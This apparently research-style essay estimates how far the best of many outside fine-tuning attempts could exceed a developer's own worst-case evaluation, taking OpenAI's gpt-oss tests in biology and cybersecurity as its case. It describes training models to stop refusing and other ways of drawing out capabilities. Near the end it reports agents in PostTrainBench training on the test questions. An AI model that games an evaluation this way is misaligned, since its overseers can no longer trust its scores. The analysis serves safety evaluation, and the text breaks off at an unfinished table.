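# Many outside fine-tuning attempts against one developer evaluation: estimating the best result

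## Why the best of many attempts can exceed one evaluation

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on chosen data or tasks. For example, training a general language model on a few thousand medical questions can make it better at medicine, and rewarding it for solving programming exercises can make it better at programming. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than the original training, so people who could never afford to build such a model can still change one. Methods that teach programming can also teach a model to break into computer networks. Before releasing a model, a developer may therefore fine-tune it for dangerous tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and treat the result as an upper limit on what others will achieve. But many others may fine-tune the model using different data and settings, and the best of their results can exceed the developer's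 even if none of them has more money or skill.

Who can try depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it generates its outputs, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing such models, includes the freedom to fine-tune in its definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples, and notes that although people often call these models open source, their developers mostly keep the training code and data private. It also describes a halfway arrangement, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, in which customers fine-tune a model through the developer's interface without ever holding the weights. The developer can then monitor what customers do and withdraw the service, neither of which is possible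 with open weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. In this context, an outside actor is anyone other than the developer who fine-tunes the released model.

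### The inability argument

A model can often do more than it does when somebody first asks. Elicitation is the work of closing that gap through careful prompting, tools such as a web browser, or fine-tuning. Evaluators need it because the rules they apply concern what a model can do. A capability threshold, for instance, is the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous under a developer's or regulator's rules. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with one such threshold in view, which OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this threshold by giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

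If a model stays below the threshold even after fine-tuning, the developer can argue that it is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous task. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe, sets out the steps. A red team (people who look for ways to cause harm) lists the strategies that a malicious user could follow. To avoid having the model help with something like building a weapon, the red team then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless but chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The developer fine-tunes the model on the proxy tasks and finds that it still fails. To conclude that the model is safe, the developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will stay incapable however people modify it during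 its use, and that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users at finding strategies.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the inability argument as the core of developers' safety cases up to then. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected other arguments to replace it in the long run, once models cross the thresholds. For closed models, this change had begun by mid-2025, when OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, as Wallace and colleagues mention. The obvious substitute is a control argument, which holds that a capable model is safe because the developer restricts and monitors it. That argument requires the developer to keep the weights secure, so the safety case for an open-weight model has to depend mostly on the inability argument.

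One success on the proxy tasks proves that a model has an ability, but a failure proves only that this effort did not find it. *Safety Cases* lists ordinary reasons why an effort might fail to find an ability: the model could do the task by a route that the training examples do not show, the training process could go wrong, or the examples could be too few or too similar. All of these depend on choices that another actor would make differently. Yet the evidence has to support a claim about every possible modification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example that the system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", but the developer has tried only its own modifications.

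For a model with many users, "sufficiently competitive with users" has to mean competitive with whichever user does best. That is a much harder standard than being at least as good as a typical user, or even as good as any user we can name.

### Runs and attempts

To say how much harder, we need to distinguish runs from attempts. A run is one training of one model with one set of choices. These include the data, the method, the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step) and the seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data). An attempt is one actor's whole effort, which may include many runs and ends in the model the actor keeps.

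When a developer reports "a fine-tuned version" of its model, that one attempt usually included many runs. Wallace and colleagues, for example, mention initial experiments, hyperparameter tuning, a separate set of exercises for deciding when to stop, and other training methods that they found no better.

If a developer trains forty models, varying the learning rate and the seed, and keeps the one with the highest score, it has made one attempt, and that score is already the best of forty. An outside actor who does the same has also made one attempt. Comparing the developer's forty runs with the final models of nine outside actors would count the developer's discarded models but not theirs. The developer would seem to have made more than four times as many attempts as the nine actors combined, when each of the ten has made one. The forty runs also have much more in common than forty separate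 attempts would, because the same people chose the data and the method, based on the same theory of what the model was missing. If the theory is wrong, all forty runs share the mistake. A second attempt would require something like another team with the same model and goal, choosing its own approach without seeing the first team's work.

### How often the best attempt is an outside one

Let the developer make $m$ attempts and outside actors make $n$, and let everyone score their final models on the same test. Two assumptions are enough. The scores come from the same continuous distribution, so that no two attempts tie. And the attempts are exchangeable, which means that shuffling which score belongs to which attempt would not change the probability of any pattern of results. In plainer words, before the results are in, knowing that an attempt is the developer's gives no reason to expect a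 better or a worse score from it. Then the probability that the best of all $m+n$ attempts is an outside one is

$$\frac{n}{m+n}.$$

By exchangeability, swapping the labels of any two attempts leaves the probabilities unchanged, so all $m+n$ attempts have the same chance of being the best. Since there are no ties, exactly one attempt is the best, so each has probability $1/(m+n)$. Outside actors make $n$ of the attempts, so the probability that the best attempt is one of theirs is $n/(m+n)$. For example, one developer attempt and two outside attempts can finish in six equally likely orders, and an outside attempt comes first in four of them.

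One developer attempt against nine outside attempts thus gives a 90% chance that the best is an outside one. Twenty against 980 gives 98%.

No bell curve enters into this, nor any other shape. Mathematicians know the result from the theory of records, which studies how often a new observation beats all earlier ones. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, derives it for observations that arrive in batches: the chance that the newest batch contains a new record equals its share of all the observations so far. *A record-driven growth process* (2008) gives the reason why the shape drops out, which is that the definition of a record involves only inequalities between the observations. The same thing is visible in the calculus if the attempts are independent and $m=1$. Write $p(x)$ for the density of scores and $F(x)$ for the share of attempts that score below $x$. The developer stays first if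 all $n$ outside attempts fall below its score, so

$$P(\text{developer stays first}) = \int p(x)\,F(x)^n\,dx = \int_0^1 u^n\,du = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The substitution $u = F(x)$ replaces each score by its percentile, and the curve disappears.

Outside attempts are not mostly better than the developer's. By the same symmetry, a given outside attempt beats all $m$ developer attempts with probability $1/(m+1)$, so on average $n/(m+1)$ of the $n$ outside attempts do.

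| Developer attempts | Outside attempts | Chance that the best is an outside one | Average number of outside attempts above the developer's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | about 1 |
| 20 | 980 | 98% | about 47 |

In the bottom row, the developer's best result beats about 930 of the 980 outside attempts on average, but at least one of the others almost certainly beats it.

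A developer can't easily solve this problem by making more attempts. To reduce the chance that an outside attempt beats its best result to 10%, it would need nine attempts for every outside one, or 8,820 against 980. Early results after release are also weak evidence that the developer's best will hold. If the developer has made twenty attempts, there is an 80% chance (20/25) that none of the first five outside attempts beats its best, but only a 2% chance that none of the 980 does.

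Real attempts are not independent, since they all start from the same model and many will draw on the same public data. Exchangeability can still hold if these shared influences affect the developer and outside actors alike, but not if the outside attempts resemble one another more than they resemble the developer's. If nine outside actors download the same recipe and follow it closely, their work is closer to one attempt than nine, and the chance that the best of them exceeds the developer's result falls from 90% towards 50%. Ties also lower this chance, which drops to zero on a test so hard that every attempt scores zero.

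### What the ranking leaves open

A 90% chance that somebody outside does better than the developer concerns only how the attempts rank, so it is not a 90% chance that the model is dangerous. If every attempt were ten times as far from the average, the ranking would stay the same, but the gap between the best attempt and the developer's would be ten times as wide. The size of that gap therefore depends on how much attempts vary, which cannot be worked out from symmetry alone.

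Whether the excess matters depends on where the danger threshold lies. If a developer's fine-tuned model gets 20% on a proxy test and the danger begins at 80%, then 980 outside actors may well beat 20% without any of them coming near 80%. One strong attempt by the developer can therefore be enough if its result is far below the threshold. *Safety Cases* recommends that developers show such a margin of safety, for instance by testing easier versions of the dangerous task and finding that the model fails even those.

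A single evaluation can also be good enough because the developer is better at fine-tuning than everyone else. Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and it may well fail for a large AI company fine-tuning its own model with its own best methods. The integral above gives some idea of how much better the developer would have to be. If its score lies at the 99th percentile of independent outside attempts, the best of nine attempts has only about a 9% chance of beating it, but the best of 980 almost certainly will, because the chance that none does is $0.99^{980}$, or about 0.00005. For an even chance of staying first against 980, the developer needs a result that only about one outside attempt in 1,400 would beat. Some developers may manage that, particularly where attempts hardly differ and a small advantage puts the developer ahead of nearly everybody. Whether a given developer does is an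 empirical question, and most of the disagreement about a single strong evaluation is about this question.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Krug recounts how the statistician Yang tried to explain Olympic records by growth in the number of potential competitors, which he put at a factor of about 1.08 from one Games to the next. By the symmetry argument, that growth should produce a new record in any given event at about 7% of Games. Records fell much more often than growth alone could explain, and later researchers turned to models in which the athletes themselves improve. Fine-tuners may improve too. Someone who fine-tunes a model two years after its release can have data, training methods and supporting software that did not exist when the developer ran its tests, and then $n/(m+n)$ is too low.

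An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will stay under the threshold must first decide which attempts count, because a hobbyist's afternoon of work and a funded team's six months do not belong in one distribution. The evaluator then estimates how much the final models from those attempts differ in score. The number of attempts and this spread together give an estimate of the best result, after an allowance for any advantage the developer has. Because the estimate concerns attempts that have not happened yet, the evaluator should check it against real attempts by outside teams before release. The evaluator can then set a margin, which is how far below the threshold the developer's own result has to be for the best outside result to stay below it too.

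## What OpenAI's fine-tuning test of gpt-oss sampled

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning, and their paper describes the best documented case of a developer testing its own open-weight model this way. How much we can learn from the test about other people's attempts depends on which choices the team varied and which it made only once.

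The team imagined an adversary with technical skill, the ability to collect data on the dangerous subject, and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. This adversary could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this adversary, the team used OpenAI's training software and its most effective methods on a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model.

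The released model refuses many harmful requests, so a low score on a dangerous task could reflect refusal rather than inability. OpenAI therefore rewarded the model for complying. After some hyperparameter tuning, it refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

### The biology attempt

For biology, the team continued the reinforcement learning with the model given access to a web browser, because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing raises scores on tests of biological risk. The training data included public sets of biology and chemistry questions, internal sets, and the browsing tasks OpenAI had used for its Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

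They then compared the fine-tuned model with human experts and with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely appears in print | 80% | Below | One point above |
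| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in protocols from experts' own laboratory work | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The 80% baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together, while the 36.4% baseline is the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, also gives the individual figure for Tacit Knowledge, 63%, which every model in the comparison beat.

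Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Outside actors can do both, although they may not have OpenAI's browsing data. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, worked with the team on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The team also compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but it clearly beat all three only on TroubleshootingBench. Because the other models were not fine-tuned, the comparison probably understates what people could already do with them. This supports a separate argument for release, that gpt-oss adds little to the existing danger. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper,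 Wallace and colleagues conclude that the "net new harm" is limited.

That argument can hold even if an outside actor later beats OpenAI's result, as long as similar work would improve the rival models just as much. But it doesn't set an upper limit on the danger. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach the "High" threshold.

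### The cybersecurity attempt

The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. The challenges covered cryptography, web applications and several other areas. The model had a terminal with hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

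Training raised the professional score slightly, within the uncertainty of the original model's score. In OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without help. These failures don't show how large the margin is, but they are better evidence of one than the comparison with o3, because an outside actor would need a model that can do something none of these models could.

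To find a better method, the team then trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and tried again with solutions that gpt-oss had reworded. They also let the model propose several actions at each step and choose among them. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

These results make it less likely that OpenAI missed an easy improvement, but they all belong to one team's attempt.

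### Repeated tries of one model

A model that fails a challenge once may solve it on another try. For each challenge, OpenAI let the model try 16 times and used the results to estimate how often it would succeed at least once in 12 tries. Wallace and colleagues also asked how many tries the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted this curve to the results:

$$\text{share solved within } k \text{ tries} = 1-(1-p)^{k^\alpha}.$$

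Here $p$ is the share solved on a single try, and $\alpha$ describes how much the tries have in common. The tries are independent if $\alpha=1$, and further tries help less if $\alpha$ is smaller, because the model tends to fail on the same problems again. The team's estimate, which it calls naive, was 367 tries.

Suppose, for illustration, that a single try solves 20% of the challenges. Seven independent tries would then solve more than 75%. This model needed 367 tries to do that, which would make $\alpha$ about 0.31 and those 367 tries equivalent to only about six independent ones.

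Whether 367 tries would deter an attacker depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced actor could make that many when searching open-source code for weaknesses, where a failed try does little harm to the attacker. Someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not try that often.

All these tries use the same trained model. Another fine-tuning attempt would produce a different model, which might solve more challenges on a single try or fail on different ones. In the illustration, another team's model that solved 30% on a single try would need about 80 tries to reach 75%, if $\alpha$ stayed the same. More tries of OpenAI's model could not show whether such a team exists.

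The same limit applies to the paper's confidence intervals. For the cybersecurity results, the team repeatedly resampled the model's existing tries at each challenge, with replacement, and recalculated the score each time. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those scores, so it covers the middle 90%, although the paper labels it a 95% interval. It shows how much the score might change if the same model tried the same challenges again, but does not cover what would happen with other challenges, another seed or another team.

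For biology, Wallace and colleagues say only that they "bootstrapped" the intervals, meaning they also resampled existing results. They do not say whether they resampled questions, answers or both. Whichever they resampled, the intervals cannot include differences between training runs, because the paper describes only one main biology run and resampling one model's answers does not show how a model from another run would answer.

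### What varied and what did not

Neither the paper nor its appendices report that the team repeated a training run to see how much the result changed. The team varied other things, but the published results show the effects of only some of them.

| Choice | What OpenAI did | What the published results show |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | Repeated tries at the same questions | How the score rises with more tries |
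| Use of the trained model | Majority votes in biology, a choice among proposed actions in cybersecurity | No gain from voting, a small gain from choosing |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning in both domains, imitation of solutions in cybersecurity | No gain from imitation |
| Training data | One main mix for each domain, after early experiments and outside advice | No comparison of final scores across different mixes |
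| Hyperparameters | Some tuning | No scores for each setting |
| Seed | No repeats reported | Nothing about differences between seeds |
| Team | One team, with outside reviewers | Nothing about differences between teams |

OpenAI made one attempt in each domain, which gives one score and no estimate of how much scores would vary between attempts. The usual formula for that variation divides by the number of attempts minus one, which is zero here.

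The paper and OpenAI's model card disagree slightly on Tacit Knowledge, which suggests some caution about narrow differences in score. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beats o3 by one point in the paper, but o3 has the highest score in the card. Wallace and colleagues warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable, because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the release version. It is unclear from either document whether the team repeated the fine-tuning on the release version. If it did, the repeat would be the closest thing to a second run, but we could not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of changing the starting model.

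### What other actors could do differently

Wallace and colleagues name several reasons they may have fallen short of the model's maximum, and another actor could try to fix each one. Their training sets were small and left out many skills. For example, the sets had plenty of cryptography challenges but no real software weaknesses that the software's makers did not yet know about. An actor with a collection of those weaknesses could train the model in a skill that OpenAI's data did not teach.

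The software around the model was also simple. It gave the model a browser or a terminal, whereas other researchers have improved results with systems that track progress and hand parts of a task to separate agents. Specialised hacking software might also help, as might combining several models. An outside actor could use these methods to get more from a model fine-tuned no better than OpenAI's.

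The third possibility is more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology out of that text. Someone could train the model further on documents like those removed, which might add knowledge that reinforcement learning alone cannot.

However, gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so the team expected more of it to bring modest, targeted improvements rather than a large jump in general ability. The cybersecurity failures fit this expectation. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. These are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, which OpenAI had already trained the model heavily on. Browsing did not help much either. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned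 up useful information in only 4%.

Some evidence also suggests that training on more biology text would not bring an easy gain. The team compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The filtering seems to have removed little useful knowledge, so putting the documents back may add little. But these are two different models, and the team did not do the extra pre-training.

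I am more confident that gains would be modest from more of the same reinforcement learning than from the directions the team did not test. OpenAI is also cautious, writing in its model card that the capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds" because better software or elicitation could raise them substantially.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11. It also checked with its own researchers that it was using the best hyperparameters, and changed them where necessary.

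METR made 17 of the recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. Six of the 17 were high-urgency, and METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. For instance, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data.

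ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI was using at the time on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. If gpt-oss had passed it, the case that the model was below the threshold would have been much weaker. The model fell short even after training aimed at this skill, which counts in OpenAI's favour. Another team might have done better with errors written by working biologists instead of by o3.

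The high-urgency item that OpenAI only partly addressed was METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. Outside readers can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but without the thresholds they cannot calculate how much better another attempt would have to do to reach "High".

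METR's review was limited. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, while an outside actor can work on a released model for years. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and its instructions excluded actors with more resources than those in OpenAI's threat model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published account. METR says the approval process removed one reference to an earlier draft but changed none of its conclusions.

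The reviewers improved OpenAI's attempt by advising on a method that OpenAI had already chosen. They did not fine-tune the model independently. Their advice therefore makes OpenAI's score harder for an outside actor to beat, but it doesn't show how much the scores of separate teams would differ.

### What other developers publish

Even one documented attempt is unusual. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Only the documentation for gpt-oss mentioned tests of what people could do by modifying the model. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Casper and colleagues chose the models in October 2025, so their survey does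 not cover later releases such as Meta's Muse Glimmer.

Some developers now endorse this kind of testing in principle. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. They call tests under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open release, and tell developers to consider "a distribution of possible downstream model variants". They also describe Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, in which selected security partners evaluated the model first and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations. Staging a release this way gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights.

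Testing simulated modifications gives a lower bound on what others could extract from a model, since a modification that nobody has tried may work better. Tse and colleagues instead say that simulated modifications provide "tighter upper bounds". The framework's guidance on risk analysis lists many kinds of modification to test, but does not explain how to estimate the best result from a limited number of attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats rigorously estimating a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic modifications as an open research problem.

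## Whose attempts count and how many there are

To estimate the best result of many attempts, an evaluator has to decide whose attempts to include. Suppose that after a developer releases a model, a drug company fine-tunes it to plan laboratory work and keeps the result on its own servers. A university group publishes a slightly weaker model trained on similar data. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon trains a third, much worse model at home. The company's model is the best anyone has made. The university's is the best published model, and also the best one available to the person who means harm, who can download it.

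An evaluator could treat any of these as "the maximum", and each implies a different number of attempts.

Taken literally, the inability argument is that nobody can make the model dangerous, so one dangerous model on a company's private server refutes it. The right choice for this argument is therefore the best model anyone makes, public or private. Private models can also reach other people, since an employee can leak one or a thief can copy it. Including private attempts gives the largest total, but outsiders can't see most of them.

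The best published model is easier to study because people can find, download and test it. An evaluator can therefore check the estimating method on the published derivatives of an earlier release. The number of attempts is smaller because it excludes all private ones, whether harmless or malicious.

The best model held by someone who means harm is the one most closely connected to actual harm. The number of attempts that count towards it depends on where such people get their models. It might be in single figures if they use only models they train themselves, but if they also use models that others publish, it includes every published attempt they can find and recognise as good.

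### The case for a small number

Few people want to cause mass harm, and most of those who do could not fine-tune a large model well. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people wanted to use a particular model for a biological attack and that one in a hundred had the skill and resources of the adversary in OpenAI's test. That would give five attempts, all by people who would have to work in secret and couldn't easily ask experts for help.

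A shortage of data might further reduce the number of attempts. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear how much the need for training data limits people. If good examples of dangerous laboratory work are hard to get, cheap computing will not help much.

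An actor who trains several models also has to recognise the best one. OpenAI had private tests and could compare its model with human experts. A novice who trains nine models to help with a laboratory procedure, but cannot judge their answers, can only choose one at random, so the chosen model will on average be no better than if the novice had trained only one.

A partly reliable test gives something in between. Let $r$ be the correlation between the models' true abilities and their test scores, so that $r=1$ for a perfect test and $r=0$ for a useless one. If abilities and scores together follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve) with average ability $\mu$, and the actor picks the model with the highest test score, then

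$$E[\text{ability of the chosen model}]-\mu = r\,\bigl(E[\text{ability of the best model}]-\mu\bigr).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the actor gets half the benefit of choosing among several models. Choosing among nine models with such a test is slightly worse than choosing among three with a perfect test.

How reliably the actor can test a model depends on the domain. A hacker can check whether a model has broken into a practice system. In biology, the actor could use published exam questions, but a good score doesn't prove that the model can guide a novice through real laboratory work. Finding out by experiment is slow, expensive and dangerous. This part of the argument is therefore much stronger for biology than for cybersecurity.

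### Capable models from harmless specialists

The argument for a small number of attempts assumes that malicious actors do their own training and testing, but they can also use the work of specialists with harmless aims. A company that sells software to biologists may have good data, employees who can tell whether an answer is right, and a commercial reason to make its model as capable as possible. If it publishes its best model along with the test results, anyone can download that model without having to work out which one is best.

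METR mentioned a case like this in a footnote to its review of OpenAI's test. If a biology start-up did major retraining of gpt-oss and released the weights for others to use, that would fall outside OpenAI's threat model, which assumed an adversary who was both malicious and good at fine-tuning. In this case, the start-up would have the skill and someone else would have the bad intentions.

People build on one another's modified models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, reports that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of modification. The second round may need much less skill than the first. If the start-up's model still refused dangerous requests, a malicious user would only have to remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text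 models.

The reply depends on specialists publishing their models, and many have good reasons not to. A start-up, for example, may keep its model private to protect an advantage over competitors. Skill at designing medicines may also help little with the steps in making a weapon that novices find hardest.

A malicious user would also have to find the right model. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads (Hugging Face, 2026), so a good one can easily go unnoticed. Model descriptions often don't help much. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that descriptions of modified models are on average about half as long as those of the models they came from. About 30% of modified models have descriptions that mention automatic generation.

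Even so, if malicious actors make only a handful of serious attempts, a few good published models could double the number of models available to them. An evaluator who has to pick one maximum should therefore usually pick the best model available to someone who means harm, including models published by harmless specialists. A start-up with a larger budget than OpenAI's adversary may also get better results on average, in which case its attempts need their own score distribution. To claim that nobody can make the model dangerous, a developer has to include private attempts as well.

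### Downloads, conversions and real training

Casper and colleagues report over 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a total of 37.8 million by 23 May 2026. Neither figure is a count of attempts, or even of people. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, including those from automated software tests. A program that fetches a model once an hour adds about 720 downloads a month. But a company can download the model once and serve thousands of customers from its own copy.

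Counting derivatives, the models that people make from an existing one and upload, comes closer to counting attempts, but the totals depend heavily on the definition. For Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research cites Hugging Face's report from that August, which gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. At about the same time, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen, Fortune (2026) reported. All the Qwen figures cover the whole family, which has more than 460 models by Alibaba's count.

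Many derivatives involve no training. Quantization stores the weights with less precision so a model can run on cheaper hardware. A conversion repackages the same weights in another file format. For example, 66ton99, in *gpt-oss-120b*, calls a Hugging Face user's version of OpenAI's model for different software "a conversion artifact, not a retrained checkpoint". Hugging Face still lists OpenAI's model as its base.

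A merge combines the weights of several existing models, usually without training on new data. Because a merge could bring together skills from separate attempts, an evaluator should look at merges separately, though Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer than other derivatives. Fine-tunes involve training, as do most adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to the original model.

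The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 model shows how much this sorting can matter. Laufer and colleagues found 146 derivatives of it. Eighteen of these came directly from IBM's model, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own.

Lambert and Brand count only derivatives that have a tag naming the parent model and more than five downloads, and they exclude common conversion formats. Some spam still got through in June 2024. The download filter is sensible for measuring popularity, but it could remove the best result an evaluator is trying to estimate, because a very capable model may have only three downloads.

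Sorting the remaining models by subject takes more work. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found task labels on only 49.2% of the Hugging Face models it collected. Even with a label such as "text generation", an evaluator can't tell whether the model was trained on biology.

An evaluator could instead take a random sample of an earlier model's derivatives, read their descriptions, look up their training data and test the ones that seem relevant. In a sample of 300, a subject covering 1% of derivatives would appear about three times, and one covering 4% about twelve times. If an uploader has not named the parent model, researchers can sometimes work out the ancestry from the weights alone, as Casper and colleagues describe.

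### AI agents as extra actors

AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by using tools such as code, could also increase the number of attempts without more people making them. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model, a test on which to raise its score, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. The agents had to find their own data, choose their own methods and write the training code. Each attempt used up to about $30 of chip time, and running the agent cost another $4.62 in one example.

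The agents' models mostly scored well below the developers' own fine-tuned versions, but each attempt costs little enough that one person could pay for many. Gpt-oss-120b would cost more to train, because it has 117 billion parameters and the models in this experiment had at most about four billion. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face, the model can be fine-tuned on a single H100 node. A node usually has eight chips, so ten hours would cost $200 to $240 at the prices that Rank and colleagues assume. A thousand such attempts would cost $200,000 to $240,000 in chip time, well within the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's adversary. But ten hours may not be enough to train a model of this size well.

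If one person starts a thousand agents and keeps the best model, that is a single attempt by the definition used so far, though possibly a very strong one. To estimate the maximum, it is more useful to treat each agent as a separate actor, as long as it chooses its own data and method without seeing what the others do. The developer can also use agents, including before release, so the evaluator then has to count those agents in the same way.

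A thousand agents are still unlikely to match a thousand independent teams. Agents based on the same language model may search for the same data and settle on the same method. Their owner also needs a reliable test to tell which result is best. Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions, which can give a poor model the highest score.

### A worked estimate

An evaluator has to estimate the number of attempts before the new model is released. It has no derivatives to count yet, so the estimate has to start from earlier models. Suppose a new open-weight model becomes as popular as gpt-oss-120b and the evaluator is concerned about biology.

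In March 2026, Qwen had about 113,000 derivatives by Hugging Face's narrower count and 942 million downloads by Lambert and Brand's figures, or about 120 derivatives per million downloads. At the same rate, a model with gpt-oss-120b's 37.8 million downloads would have about 4,500 derivatives.

This is probably too high for a large model, because many of Qwen's downloads and derivatives come from small models, which are easier to fine-tune. Lambert and Brand note that people use DeepSeek's flagship models heavily but don't make a broad range of derivatives from them. The middle estimate below therefore starts with a third of Qwen's rate, and the low estimate starts with a family about as large as Granite 3.1's.

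| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public derivatives | 150 | 1,500 | 4,500 | Assumption from Granite 3.1 (low) and Qwen (middle and high) |
| Share that involve training | 20% | 30% | 60% | Assumption around Granite's 5 in 18 |
| Share of those trained on relevant biology | 1% | 4% | 10% | Guess |
| Separate attempts per uploaded model | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | Guess, since one actor may upload several versions |
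| Share with skill and resources comparable to the developer's | 1/10 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Guess |
| **Relevant published attempts** | **0.01** | **3** | **135** | Product of the rows above |
| Private harmless attempts for each published one | 0 | 4 | 9 | Guess |
| Serious private attempts by malicious actors | 1 | 2 | 15 | Guess |
| Share of relevant published models that malicious actors find and recognise | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | Guess |

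In the middle column, for example, 30% of 1,500 derivatives leaves 450 that involve training, and 4% of those leaves 18 trained on relevant biology. Those 18 uploads come from nine attempts, three of which are comparable to the developer's.

The last three rows give the number of attempts for each maximum. For the best model held by someone who means harm, the middle estimate is four attempts, counting two by malicious actors themselves and two that produced published models they can find. For the best model anyone makes, it is 17, counting the three published attempts, twelve private harmless ones and the two malicious ones.

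| Maximum | Low | Middle | High |
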